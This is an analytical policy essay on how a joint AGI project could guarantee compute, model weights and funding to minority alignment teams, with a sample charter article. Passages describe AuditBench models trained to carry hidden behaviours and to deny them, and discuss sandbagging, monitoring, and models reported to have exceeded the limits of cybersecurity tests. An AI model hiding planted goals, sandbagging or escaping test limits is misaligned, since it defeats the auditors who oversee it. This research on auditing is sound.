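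People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can investigate the same model any number of times without remembering earlier attempts.

Two other studies from 2025 support deeper access. Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access, which shows auditors only a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough. Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent used the differences to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, and was significantly more accurate than agents that could only ask questions. This comparison needs both versions of the model, so a team that received only the finished one could not make it.

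### AuditBench's 56 models

AuditBench is a much larger test, and its results are less favourable to weight access. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

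The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations in which the model displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had displayed the behaviour, a method inspired by the 2025 audit. At first the models often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them again not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching concealment produced the 56 models.

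The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

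| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Black-box tools that the agent operated alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Imitating the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation. Imitating the user means making the model write the user's next message, which can reveal what sort of conversations it was trained on. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with words the investigator chose.

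None of these tools requires the weights. The best tools that do, known as white-box tools, helped on some models but never matched the tools that don't. On the models trained with documents and the milder concealment method, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained with the stricter method, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The agents seem to have wasted effort on misleading clues. For instance, when the researchers steered a model towards honesty, it often claimed to have faults it did not have.

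One model had learned to criticise AI regulation, and the agent caught this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features a person can interpret, the agent caught it in 8 runs, because the features pointed to regulation and criticism of governments. It caught it in 14 runs with a tool that answers questions about activations in plain English, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that use a helper model.

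To find this kind of planted behaviour with this kind of agent, a team would do better to spend its effort on generating varied prompts. AuditBench therefore doesn't confirm that weights are the most valuable thing to give a safety team, and a project's leadership could reasonably cite the result when refusing an auditor's request for them.

It would be a poor reason to refuse a research team access, though. Black-box tools may also need more access than an ordinary customer gets, since a developer can block prefilling and raw text completion. The agent with ordinary chat succeeded about a third of the time. The tools that did best were useful only after the researchers added a helper model. They repeatedly revised their tools, testing them on 12 of the models, before the main comparison. They also had to filter the sparse autoencoders' output in several stages because the raw results were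 too long and noisy for the agent. A team that could not experiment freely on a model would have trouble doing that work.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that white-box results may improve as agents get better at using the same clues. But the current results may be better than they would be on a model with a naturally acquired fault, because fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it, which may make it easier to inspect. The main results come from a single base model that is far behind the current frontier. AuditBench's agents could not fine-tune the suspect models, read their training data or compare checkpoints, so the benchmark provides no evidence about the value of those methods.

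### What METR and government institutes receive

Outside evaluators have usually received much less than weights. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that, under agreements signed in 2024, the institute would get access to major new models from both companies before and after their release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the release candidates. The US institute and the UK AI Security Institute also had early access.

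Early access does not guarantee that an institute can test what the company finally releases. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although OpenAI said its own external testing had confirmed that they worked.

METR's access has varied from one job to the next. For its review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR could query the final checkpoint and another version through an API and read the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment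 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies have since begun to provide this access, on different terms.

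Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

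OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. Each assessor gets only what its evaluation needs.

| Evaluator and company | What it studies | Main limits |
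|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture or customer data |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months; contact with pre-approved staff |
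| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,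 welcomed the four choices but noted that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Financial ties also complicate evaluators' independence. Anthropic will pay one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR takes no payment, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have given it access and free tokens.

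### Checking a claim and pursuing an idea

Embedded evaluators are a poor model for a minority team because their job is to check somebody else's claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines outside assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. For example, Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that training did not give OpenAI's models an incentive to undermine it.

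A researcher with her own theory may think the claim is the wrong one. She might believe that every model trained with rewards will eventually learn to deceive its supervisors, whatever current tests find. To investigate this, she would want to train several copies of the model with different rewards and see which changed. An evaluator with full access to the existing model and its records would still need permission to train the copies and chips to train them on.

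The time available also differs. Apollo's six researchers will have four months at OpenAI, while a minority team would have 18 months under the term used in an earlier example. A few months may be enough to search a training run for bad behaviour, but they leave little time to develop a new method if the first one fails.

Even the deepest arrangement, Anthropic's with METR, excludes the model architecture. This probably does little harm to a study of incidents, but an interpretability researcher would struggle without the architecture, because she has to know how a model's parts are connected to make sense of the numbers that pass between them.

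The two kinds of access can overlap. METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run OpenAI has chosen, and Goodfire's researchers will study unfinished models from that run. A joint project could build on this and let minority teams use everything its evaluators may see. However, if the charter promised only that, the teams could describe flaws in the main approach but not try another.

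### The risk of theft

The leadership's best reason to refuse access to the weights is that somebody might steal them. A thief who copies the weights keeps the model permanently and can remove its safeguards. In his Intelsat plan, published by Forethought, MacAskill says one benefit of a monopoly is that the weights are easier to protect, but he warns that involving more countries could make security harder.

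Suppose each organisation that holds a copy of the weights has a 2 percent chance of losing it in a given year. If five minority teams as careful as the project also keep copies on their own premises, the chance that at least one organisation loses its copy rises from 2 to 11 percent. If the teams have weaker security and each has a 5 percent chance of losing its copy, the overall chance rises to 24 percent.

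Small research organisations attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole one of its API keys, which let the thief run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

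A model can also escape during an experiment. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had seen models go beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests, some of which use reduced safeguards. The developers have had similar accidents on their own systems, so moving every experiment in-house would not remove this risk, although there would be fewer places to monitor.

Having minority researchers work in secure rooms addresses most of the objection about theft. Researchers in a joint project need to use the weights, but they don't need their own copy. They can work in the project's buildings on the project's machines, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic. The number of copies stays the same, so the extra risk comes from the extra people. If 1,000 employees can already reach the weights, adding 50 minority researchers increases that number by 5 percent. The drawback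 for the researchers is that their opponents run the building and could read their files or see whom they talk to. A charter would need to put someone other than the leadership in charge of those files and any records of the researchers' contacts.

A second method is to let researchers inspect a model remotely, through software that returns activations or runs a fine-tuning job while the weights stay on the project's machines. The project could limit how much data leaves those machines. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a team limited to sending out 10 gigabytes a day would need 200 days to copy it, which gives guards plenty of time to notice.

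The same limit would hamper honest researchers who want to analyse activations elsewhere. If each layer of a model produces 10,000 numbers per token, again at two bytes each, 10 gigabytes would hold one layer's activations for 500,000 tokens, about the length of four novels. Interpretability studies often need far more. The team would have to analyse the activations on chips beside the model and export only the results, which is another reason to reserve compute inside the project instead of giving the team a budget to rent chips outside.

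Remote tools also limit researchers to functions that somebody has already built, and a team with an unfamiliar theory is the most likely to need one that doesn't exist. Such a team should be able to run its own code on the servers that hold the weights, after a security check limited to whether the code could leak them.

### How old can a checkpoint be?

The project could also give minority teams an older or smaller model, so that a thief would get less. Sharing only older models protects the project's lead better than it protects the public. An old model is less useful to a rival that wants to catch up, but if it is good enough to help someone attack hospitals or make a biological weapon, it remains so after the project builds newer ones.

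A delay in getting checkpoints sets researchers further back when progress is faster, and progress has sped up. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At the new speed, six months brings as much progress as about eleven months did before, or nine to seventeen months if the ratio is anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8, METR's range. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At the end of October, a team that waited three months for each checkpoint would have been working on the first of them at best, two models behind.

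Research takes time too, so even a team with no access delay falls behind. If a new model appears every six weeks and a study takes six months, a team with immediate access will publish after four newer models have appeared. With a three-month delay, six will have appeared. Removing the delay would therefore close only a third of the gap. The team would gain more from a right to repeat its main experiment on the newest model before publishing. The repeat might take a few days.

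Whether a result still holds may depend on how the project has changed its training, not just on the model's age. All the AuditBench models in the main comparison started as the same version of Llama, but agents' success rates varied greatly with how the researchers had trained them. Averaged over the tools, agents found the hidden behaviour 51.3 percent of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent in the hardest. Tools that helped agents with the easiest group often made them less successful with the hardest. A finding about a year-old model could still hold if the project has only made the model larger, while a change in how the project trains for honesty could invalidate a finding about last month's model.

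A charter could use this to set the delay. The team would normally receive each model when the next one finishes training, so it would never be more than one model behind. It would get the new model immediately if the project had changed its training method in a way that affected the team's research. Control researchers should be exempt from the delay because they have to test their safeguards on the current model.

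A team could do some of the same research on smaller models. If the project trained a small model by the same method as the flagship, the team could study the method's effects without access to the most dangerous weights, and could run many more experiments with the same compute. But it would miss any behaviour that appears only in the largest models, which may be the behaviour its theory predicts.

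### Who can unlock the weights

Under the Intelsat plan, access could depend on national governments. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights, if technically feasible, and giving a part to each of the nine founding members. Two thirds of them, or six, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists and using the model alone.

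The scheme would also let any four members refuse access to everyone else. Four of the smaller founders would together hold only 7.5 percent of the votes on average, yet the United States, with 52 percent, could not overrule them. They might refuse because they feared theft, or because the research could embarrass a company at home.

This reverses the advantage dissenters could have in getting compute. An unusual agenda needs only one member to give it chips, and in the earlier example it had an 83 percent chance of finding one. Unlocking the weights takes six of the nine members, and if each had the same 20 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of getting six would be 0.3 percent. Governments would probably be more willing to allow research than to fund it. But even if each had a 70 percent chance of agreeing, the request would fail about one time in four, and the team would need to ask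 again for every new checkpoint.

Whether minority researchers get access to the weights depends on what the members approve. The flagship team has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If the members' approval covers a secure cluster, minority researchers who work on that cluster get access at the same time as their colleagues. But if it covers named teams or purposes, the members can approve the main programme and leave the dissenters out. A treaty should therefore require any approval for the main programme to also give the minority teams access to the model, under the same security rules.

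Divided custody could then help the dissenters. Four members that thought the leadership was neglecting a serious danger could refuse to unlock the next model until a minority team had the access it was owed. This would hold up the entire project, so they would need to be very sure that the team's complaint was justified.

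## Does compute help theoretical research? The Alignment Project

A team trying to prove a theorem about AI systems may have little immediate use for 10,000 chips or the flagship's weights. If a joint project guarantees minority teams only compute and model access, it may protect researchers who run experiments much better than those who work on theory. The Alignment Project, a grant fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), supports both kinds of research and can pay salaries as well as provide compute.

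### What the fund pays for

AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, governments, charities, investors and AI companies had raised the total to £27 million. More than 800 applications came from 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which averages about £450,000 per project if they share the full £27 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per project.

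The first round of assessment eliminated far more proposals than the expert review that followed. AISI's *How to apply* allowed about a week for that first round, which is not long to consider an unfamiliar theory.

The fund's compute is small by the standards of a joint project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the UK government announced up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud credits at the launch, and that Anthropic also offered compute. At the rental prices used earlier, £5 million buys roughly 2.2 to 4.5 million chip-hours, which one minority team with 10,000 chips would use in 9 to 19 days.

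AISI agrees a package of support with each successful applicant, which can include cash for salaries, compute credits and expert advice. Applicants can also ask for dedicated hardware if their work needs it for security, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A theorist can therefore request two salaries and no compute, while an experimental team can request mostly compute.

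AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. In a post about the list, AISI said it had deliberately focused on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, which makes the fund a useful precedent for minority agendas. But AISI also said the list was most detailed in areas where its own staff or collaborators had worked, so even a funder looking for neglected ideas may know most about those related to its own work.

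Six of the projects give an idea of the mix. AISI described three in its announcement, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describe the other three.

| Project | Planned work | Kind of research |
|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Model how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Mathematical |
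| Mechanism and information design | Use economic theory to study how rules, incentives and memory affect an AI system's behaviour | Mathematical |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Work out what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Probably mainly mathematical |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Study misalignment, robustness and trust, led by two economists | Probably mainly mathematical |
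| Precision optimisation | Develop a more predictable training method and test it at scale | Mixed |
| Scientist AI | Build a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Mainly experimental |

Going by these descriptions, four of the six are mainly mathematical or conceptual. The share among all 60 may be different, because AISI picked its three examples to show the range of the portfolio and the universities were announcing their own staff's awards. Still, these awards show that theorists can win grants from a funder that pays for their time.

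Four Canadian projects in the same programme draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that each will receive $165,000 for a year. That amount would run one minority team's 10,000 chips for less than half a day, or it might cover the salaries of one or two researchers for the whole year.

### OpenAI's case for theory outside laboratories

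OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is about a fifth of the total and enough for 12 average grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the gift as part of a division of labour. It says laboratories are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but in many other kinds of useful inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". OpenAI wants independent teams to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans.

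OpenAI also gives a reason that applies to minority agendas in general. It thinks today's dominant alignment methods may not work on more capable systems, and that fundamental breakthroughs could change the problem itself. The field would then need "uncorrelated work", or research that would not fail for the same reasons as OpenAI's own.

If OpenAI is right about who does what best, theorists may not need a place inside a joint project, because they could stay at universities and live on grants. That division of research works less well for a dissenter whose idea needs the newest model, because OpenAI assigns that kind of research to the laboratories. She can't do it from a university, and inside the project she would depend on leaders who think she is wrong. A compute guarantee is therefore most useful to experimental dissenters.

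But keeping theorists outside has a drawback. The precision optimisation project began as a theory of training by Eva Silverstein of Stanford and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca. Today's training methods make it hard to predict which of many possible models will result. With their method, the outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might let researchers steer training away from misaligned solutions. Silverstein and Surya Ganguli plan to test it at what AISI calls "meaningful scale". If the tests went well, they would eventually want to try the method on a frontier model, which an outside grant would not give them access to.

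### How a compute guarantee could favour experiments

A control team can use most of its chips within weeks and show reviewers how often its safeguards caught a misbehaving model. An agent foundations team may spend a year finding out that its definition of a goal is wrong. That can be valuable progress, but the team's chips stay idle and reviewers have no measurable results to assess. If managers can cut unused allocations, as EuroHPC can with Destination Earth, the theorists could lose compute at every review.

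The Alignment Project's terms show how hard it is to treat theoretical and empirical research equally. AISI says it has no preference between them, and it accepts papers as results. But it also requires "clear, tangible outputs" and usually pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. It recommends 4 to 6 months for projects it funds directly and 6 to 24 months for others. Theorists can commit to writing a paper in that time, but they can't guarantee that they will prove a theorem.

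In statements published by AISI, two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, support approaches that seek "provable guarantees" of alignment. Goldwasser is concerned about deliberate attacks on AI systems, while Lincoln is concerned that solutions must withstand optimisation pressure, such as a capable system searching for a way round a safeguard. Theory may be worthwhile here because a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases that testers haven't tried. However, a theorem that assumes an idealised model may not apply to the one the project has built.

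John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field already drifts towards problems on which progress is easy to see. People who choose tractable problems attract money and recruits because they have more results to show than people who attempt the hardest problems. If he is right, a compute reserve that renews teams based on visible results would make the drift worse.

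The drift has some merit, however, because an experiment can prove its author wrong. A theorist whose idea makes no testable prediction could keep her guaranteed support for years without finding out that she is mistaken. The people running a reserve shouldn't demand experiments from theorists, but they can ask them to say in advance what result or counterexample would make them give up an idea.

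Some theorists may need more time above all, rather than chips or salaries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much to develop agent foundations, said in a January 2024 strategy update that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. It decided to prioritize persuading governments to halt frontier development. More compute would not solve that problem, although a joint project might help if it used a lead over its rivals to slow down.

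### Using AI systems to do theory

The case so far assumes that theorists work with little more than pencils and whiteboards. If AI systems can do some of the research, a theory team could use its chips to run them.

The best evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) accompanied the release of 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are also about mathematics in general, where people have usually agreed on what the question means, whereas alignment theorists often have to find the right question first.

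Suppose running one copy of a capable model takes eight chips. Six theorists with 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies, or about 200 per theorist. If every copy wrote one page a day, each theorist would have about 200 pages to read daily. How much the chips help therefore depends on whether a machine can do most of the checking.

Formal proofs are much easier to check in large numbers than informal arguments. Suppose the copies produce 10,000 attempts at a problem, of which ten are correct. If the attempts are formal proofs, a proof checker rejects the 9,990 incorrect ones and the theorists read ten. If they are informal arguments, a reviewer has to judge them. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of correct arguments and 5 percent of incorrect ones would pass nine correct arguments and about 500 incorrect ones. Fewer than 2 percent of those passed would be correct, and the theorists would need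 more than 500 hours to check them all at an hour each.

| | Attempts | Correct ones that pass | Incorrect ones that pass | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Formal proofs, twice the compute | 20,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Informal arguments | 10,000 | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Informal arguments, twice the compute | 20,000 | 18 | about 1,000 | about 1,017 |

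Doubling the compute gives the first team ten more proofs for ten extra hours of reading. The second team gets nine more good arguments but needs about 500 extra hours to find them. Beyond some point, the second team would gain more from another colleague who is good at spotting mistakes than from more compute.

Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He thinks conceptual research is especially hard to automate safely because people can't evaluate it using feedback from experiments or formal methods. He is more hopeful about automating experimental work, which could then help researchers study and improve the models they want to trust with conceptual questions. If that order is right, the reserve would help experimental teams first, and conceptual researchers later if the experiments succeeded.

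A minority team may also believe that the project's models are secretly misaligned, and such a model might write flawed arguments designed to persuade the reviewer. If this raised the reviewer's error rate from 5 percent to 20 percent, about 2,000 bad arguments would pass instead of 500. A proof checker is a separate program that tests each step independently of the model, so a theorist could use a model she distrusts to search for formal proofs.

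Even a checked proof leaves a lot for people to judge. AISI's list of topics gives much attention to debate, a method in which AI systems argue about a question in front of a less capable judge. It aims to help people reward correct answers to questions they could not settle alone. One version of debate uses a "prover" and an "estimator", and an open problem is whether the estimator could do its part with less computation. A model could attempt that problem and a proof checker could verify the answer. But the check would not show whether a real human judge behaves like the judge in the theorem, and a model could still prove something true about a badly chosen definition of honesty.

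So automation may soon let theorists with precise mathematical questions use a great many chips, but those still trying to define a goal or an agent may find that more output only gives them more to read.

### Exchanging chips for salaries

The simplest remedy is to let a theory team trade some of its chips for money or staff positions. At the rental prices used earlier, 100 chips cost between $1.3 million and $2.6 million a year, as much as two to four average Alignment Project grants. A team with 10,000 chips could hire several people by trading 1 percent of them.

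Space Station partners may barter or sell their shares, but theorists would have almost no buyers for their chips if the project banned sales of compute to the main programme. The other minority teams have chips but no money. The project could instead pay the theorists from its general budget and give their chips to other minority teams, which would keep the total reserve at 50,000 chips.

If the reserved chips could go to the main programme, the leadership could buy back most of them. Buying 8,000 chips from each of the five teams would cost between $526 million and $1.05 billion a year at rental prices, only about 4 percent of the cost of the project's million chips. Each team would receive more than $100 million and might be delighted. The next year, the leadership could cut the payments in an ordinary budget, leaving the teams with neither the money nor the chips.

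Trading would also attract people who don't want to do the research. In the lottery described earlier, newcomers could win 1,000 chips for six months. If winners could sell them, each award would be worth between $6.6 million and $13 million, enough to tempt people to invent an alignment agenda. A charter could remove most of this temptation by allowing compute to be exchanged only for the cost of named staff and small expenses such as travel. An auditor could then check that the staff existed and were doing the work.

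The price also needs protection from the leadership. If a chip-hour costs the project $1.50 and the leadership values it at 50 cents, a team that exchanges its chips for salaries gets a third of what it should. The charter could tie the price to outside rental rates. If the project had absorbed the outside market, an auditor could calculate the price from the cost of electricity, buildings and replacement chips.

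Teams that exchange chips for cash also need a way to get the chips back. A theorist may spend two years on a definition and then want to test it on a real model. If rental prices have risen since the exchange, her cash will buy fewer hours than she gave up. The exchange should therefore last for a fixed period, after which the chips return to the team automatically. The period has to be long enough for the team to hire good researchers with the cash, since few would move for a three-month job. Two years might be a reasonable compromise.

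AISI avoids most of these problems because it agrees each project's mixture of cash and compute before the work starts, so there is no market for trading them. An allocator in a joint project could do the same. But she would have to judge how much of each a team needed, so she could give too little to an agenda she dislikes. Letting the team choose its own mixture within limits would leave less to her judgment.

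### Reserving use of the newest model

A charter could help theorists without any exchange if it reserved compute for running models as well as training them. A rule that reserved only "training compute" would be almost useless to a mathematician who wanted a model to search for proofs. If the rule instead reserved chip-hours for any purpose, she could use them all to run the newest model, and the project's own engineers could keep it working. The Alignment Project's compute support similarly includes API credits for using models.

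If the project gave teams a fixed amount of credit and charged them customer prices, part of the credit would pay for the project's profit margin, and managers could shrink the reserve by raising prices. Setting the reserve in chip-hours would avoid both problems, but newer models may need more chips to run. If the next model needed 16 chips per copy instead of eight, the six theorists could run 625 copies instead of 1,250. They might still be better off if the new model was much better at mathematics.

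Relying on models would also make theorists more vulnerable to a safety pause. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 covered the use of its most capable models with tools, and a proof checker that a model can call is a tool. Theorists working by hand could have continued during such a pause, but a team that relied on a current model to write and check proofs would have had to stop or change its methods. A charter could let such a team continue if the model ran on an isolated cluster with access only to the proof checker. This exception would be much safer than one for a control experiment, which may need a model that can act in a realistic setting.

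### A separate fund for theory

A joint project could also leave the compute reserve to people who need chips and set up a separate fund for theorists. This would cost very little. The whole Alignment Project is about $36 million, which would pay for a year's use of roughly 1,400 to 2,800 chips, or less than 0.3 percent of the compute in a project with a million. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) already runs a programme with a similar emphasis, called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and formal verification (the use of proofs to check software) among the programme's teams.

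A fund's weakness is that its backers can decide not to renew it. When AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published by DSIT, the government department that contains AISI, promised the same. AISI's website later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had turned down another job because of the promised round would have had no claim against anyone.

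The Alignment Project has many backers, and OpenAI says its money did not influence how AISI chose projects. A joint project could absorb OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's AI work, and its leaders would then control money that now comes from three separate companies. An endowment would protect theorists better than an annual contribution. If the joint project gave $900 million to an independent foundation that spent 4 percent of it a year, theorists would receive $36 million annually regardless of what the project's leaders thought of them. This one-time payment would be about the cost of renting 34,000 to 68,000 chips for a year, roughly the size of the whole minority reserve.

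The foundation should spend some of the money on training people. The Alignment Project supports doctoral students while they work on a funded project, but it excludes general training and expects teams to arrive with the skills they need. That is reasonable for grants of a year or two, but a neglected theory with six supporters needs students who will still be working on it in ten years.

A separate fund could also become an excuse to keep theorists away from the models. Leaders who disliked a theory could argue that its supporters already had a grant and so had no claim on the compute reserve. They could say the same of mixed projects such as Silverstein and Ganguli's, which begins with physics and later needs large training runs. A theory grant should therefore leave a team free to apply for chips at any time, on the same terms as an experimental team.

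## Writing the guarantee into a charter and enforcing it

Researchers who had counted on the Alignment Project's second round had no claim against anyone. A minority team inside a joint project would be in the same position unless the founding document gave it a right to compute and gave somebody the power to act when the project withheld that compute.

Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI is a useful text to practise on because it is short and contains no guarantee of compute. Two of its provisions would undermine one. Enforcing the project's agreements takes two thirds of the vote, so the other members could never enforce a promise that the United States, with its 52 percent, wanted to ignore. The treaty is also interim. A permanent agreement must replace it within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner, and negotiators could quietly drop the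 guarantee then.

### An illustrative article

The article below is only an illustration, and no government or institute has proposed it. Its figures follow the earlier examples.

1. Amount. Each month the project reserves 5 percent of the computing power of all the chips it owns, rents or controls, and never less than it reserved in its first month. The reserved chips are as new and as well connected as the rest.
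2. Eligible research. An alignment agenda qualifies if it received less than 5 percent of the project's ordinary alignment compute over the past year, and if its supporters have named a prediction or open question that sets it apart.
3. Models. Teams may run, inspect and retrain each of the project's models on a secure cluster. They get access when the next model finishes training, or immediately if their work depends on the current one. Any approval to unlock a model for the main programme also covers them.
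4. Allocator. An independent institute awards the compute. Its nine panellists, each acting alone, award 60 percent, its director awards 20 percent, and a lottery decides the rest.
5. Preemption. In an emergency that the treaty names, the leadership may cut the reserve for up to seven days, by no larger a percentage than it cuts the flagship run. A longer cut needs two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founding members. All cuts together may last no more than 30 days a year, and the project repays the lost share within a year.
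6. Reporting. Each month the project publishes its total chip-hours and the chip-hours that every team requested and received. An outside auditor decides what to redact.
7. Amendment. Any change needs the usual two-thirds vote and the consent of both the institute and the member that hosts the reserved chips. A reduction takes effect 18 months later. The article stays in force until a new treaty replaces it by the same procedure.
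8. Remedy. If a team receives over 2 percent less than it was owed, the scheduler runs its jobs ahead of the flagship run until it has caught up. If the shortfall lasts more than 14 days, the flagship run stops. The institute or any affected team may take the project to arbitration. None of these steps needs a vote.

The wording on the amount avoids two weak bases for a percentage, both from earlier cases. OpenAI took its percentage from a stock of chips fixed in 2023, and the Space Station's partners took theirs from whatever crew time was left over. The requirement for equally new chips keeps the leadership from filling the reserve with slower ones. Suppose half the project's million chips are old and the other half are three times as fast. A reserve of 50,000 old chips would be 5 percent of the chips but only 2.5 percent of the computing power.

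The test for eligible research uses the scheduler's records rather than the European plan's category of foundational research, which would let a director spend the whole reserve on her favourite agenda. Her lawyers could still argue that a particular agenda isn't alignment research. The institute should decide that question, and an arbitrator should overrule it only for bad faith. Otherwise, every award could lead to a legal dispute over what counts as alignment research.

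OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask for compute from executives who wanted the same chips. Putting the institute in charge of awards spares teams this, but much then depends on who appoints the panellists. Each founding member could appoint one for a single term, which would suit a panel of nine, with none appointed by the leadership. Some governments would pick people from their own national laboratories, but one open-minded panellist would be enough to give an unusual agenda a chance.

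The charter limits preemption because EuroHPC's emergency clause lets the Union judge its own claim of an emergency. When US senators asked OpenAI about compute, it answered without giving a number, and monthly figures would make that harder to do. The auditor controls redactions because Anthropic made heavy cuts to METR's assessment.

The amendment rule borrows the Space Station's requirement for the share-holder's consent. It gives an unelected institute a lot of power, and the institute could block the removal of a useless reserve for years because it wanted to keep it. A milder version would let nine tenths of the vote override the institute. The 18-month delay matches the length of a team's term in the earlier example, so a hostile vote could not end work already under way.

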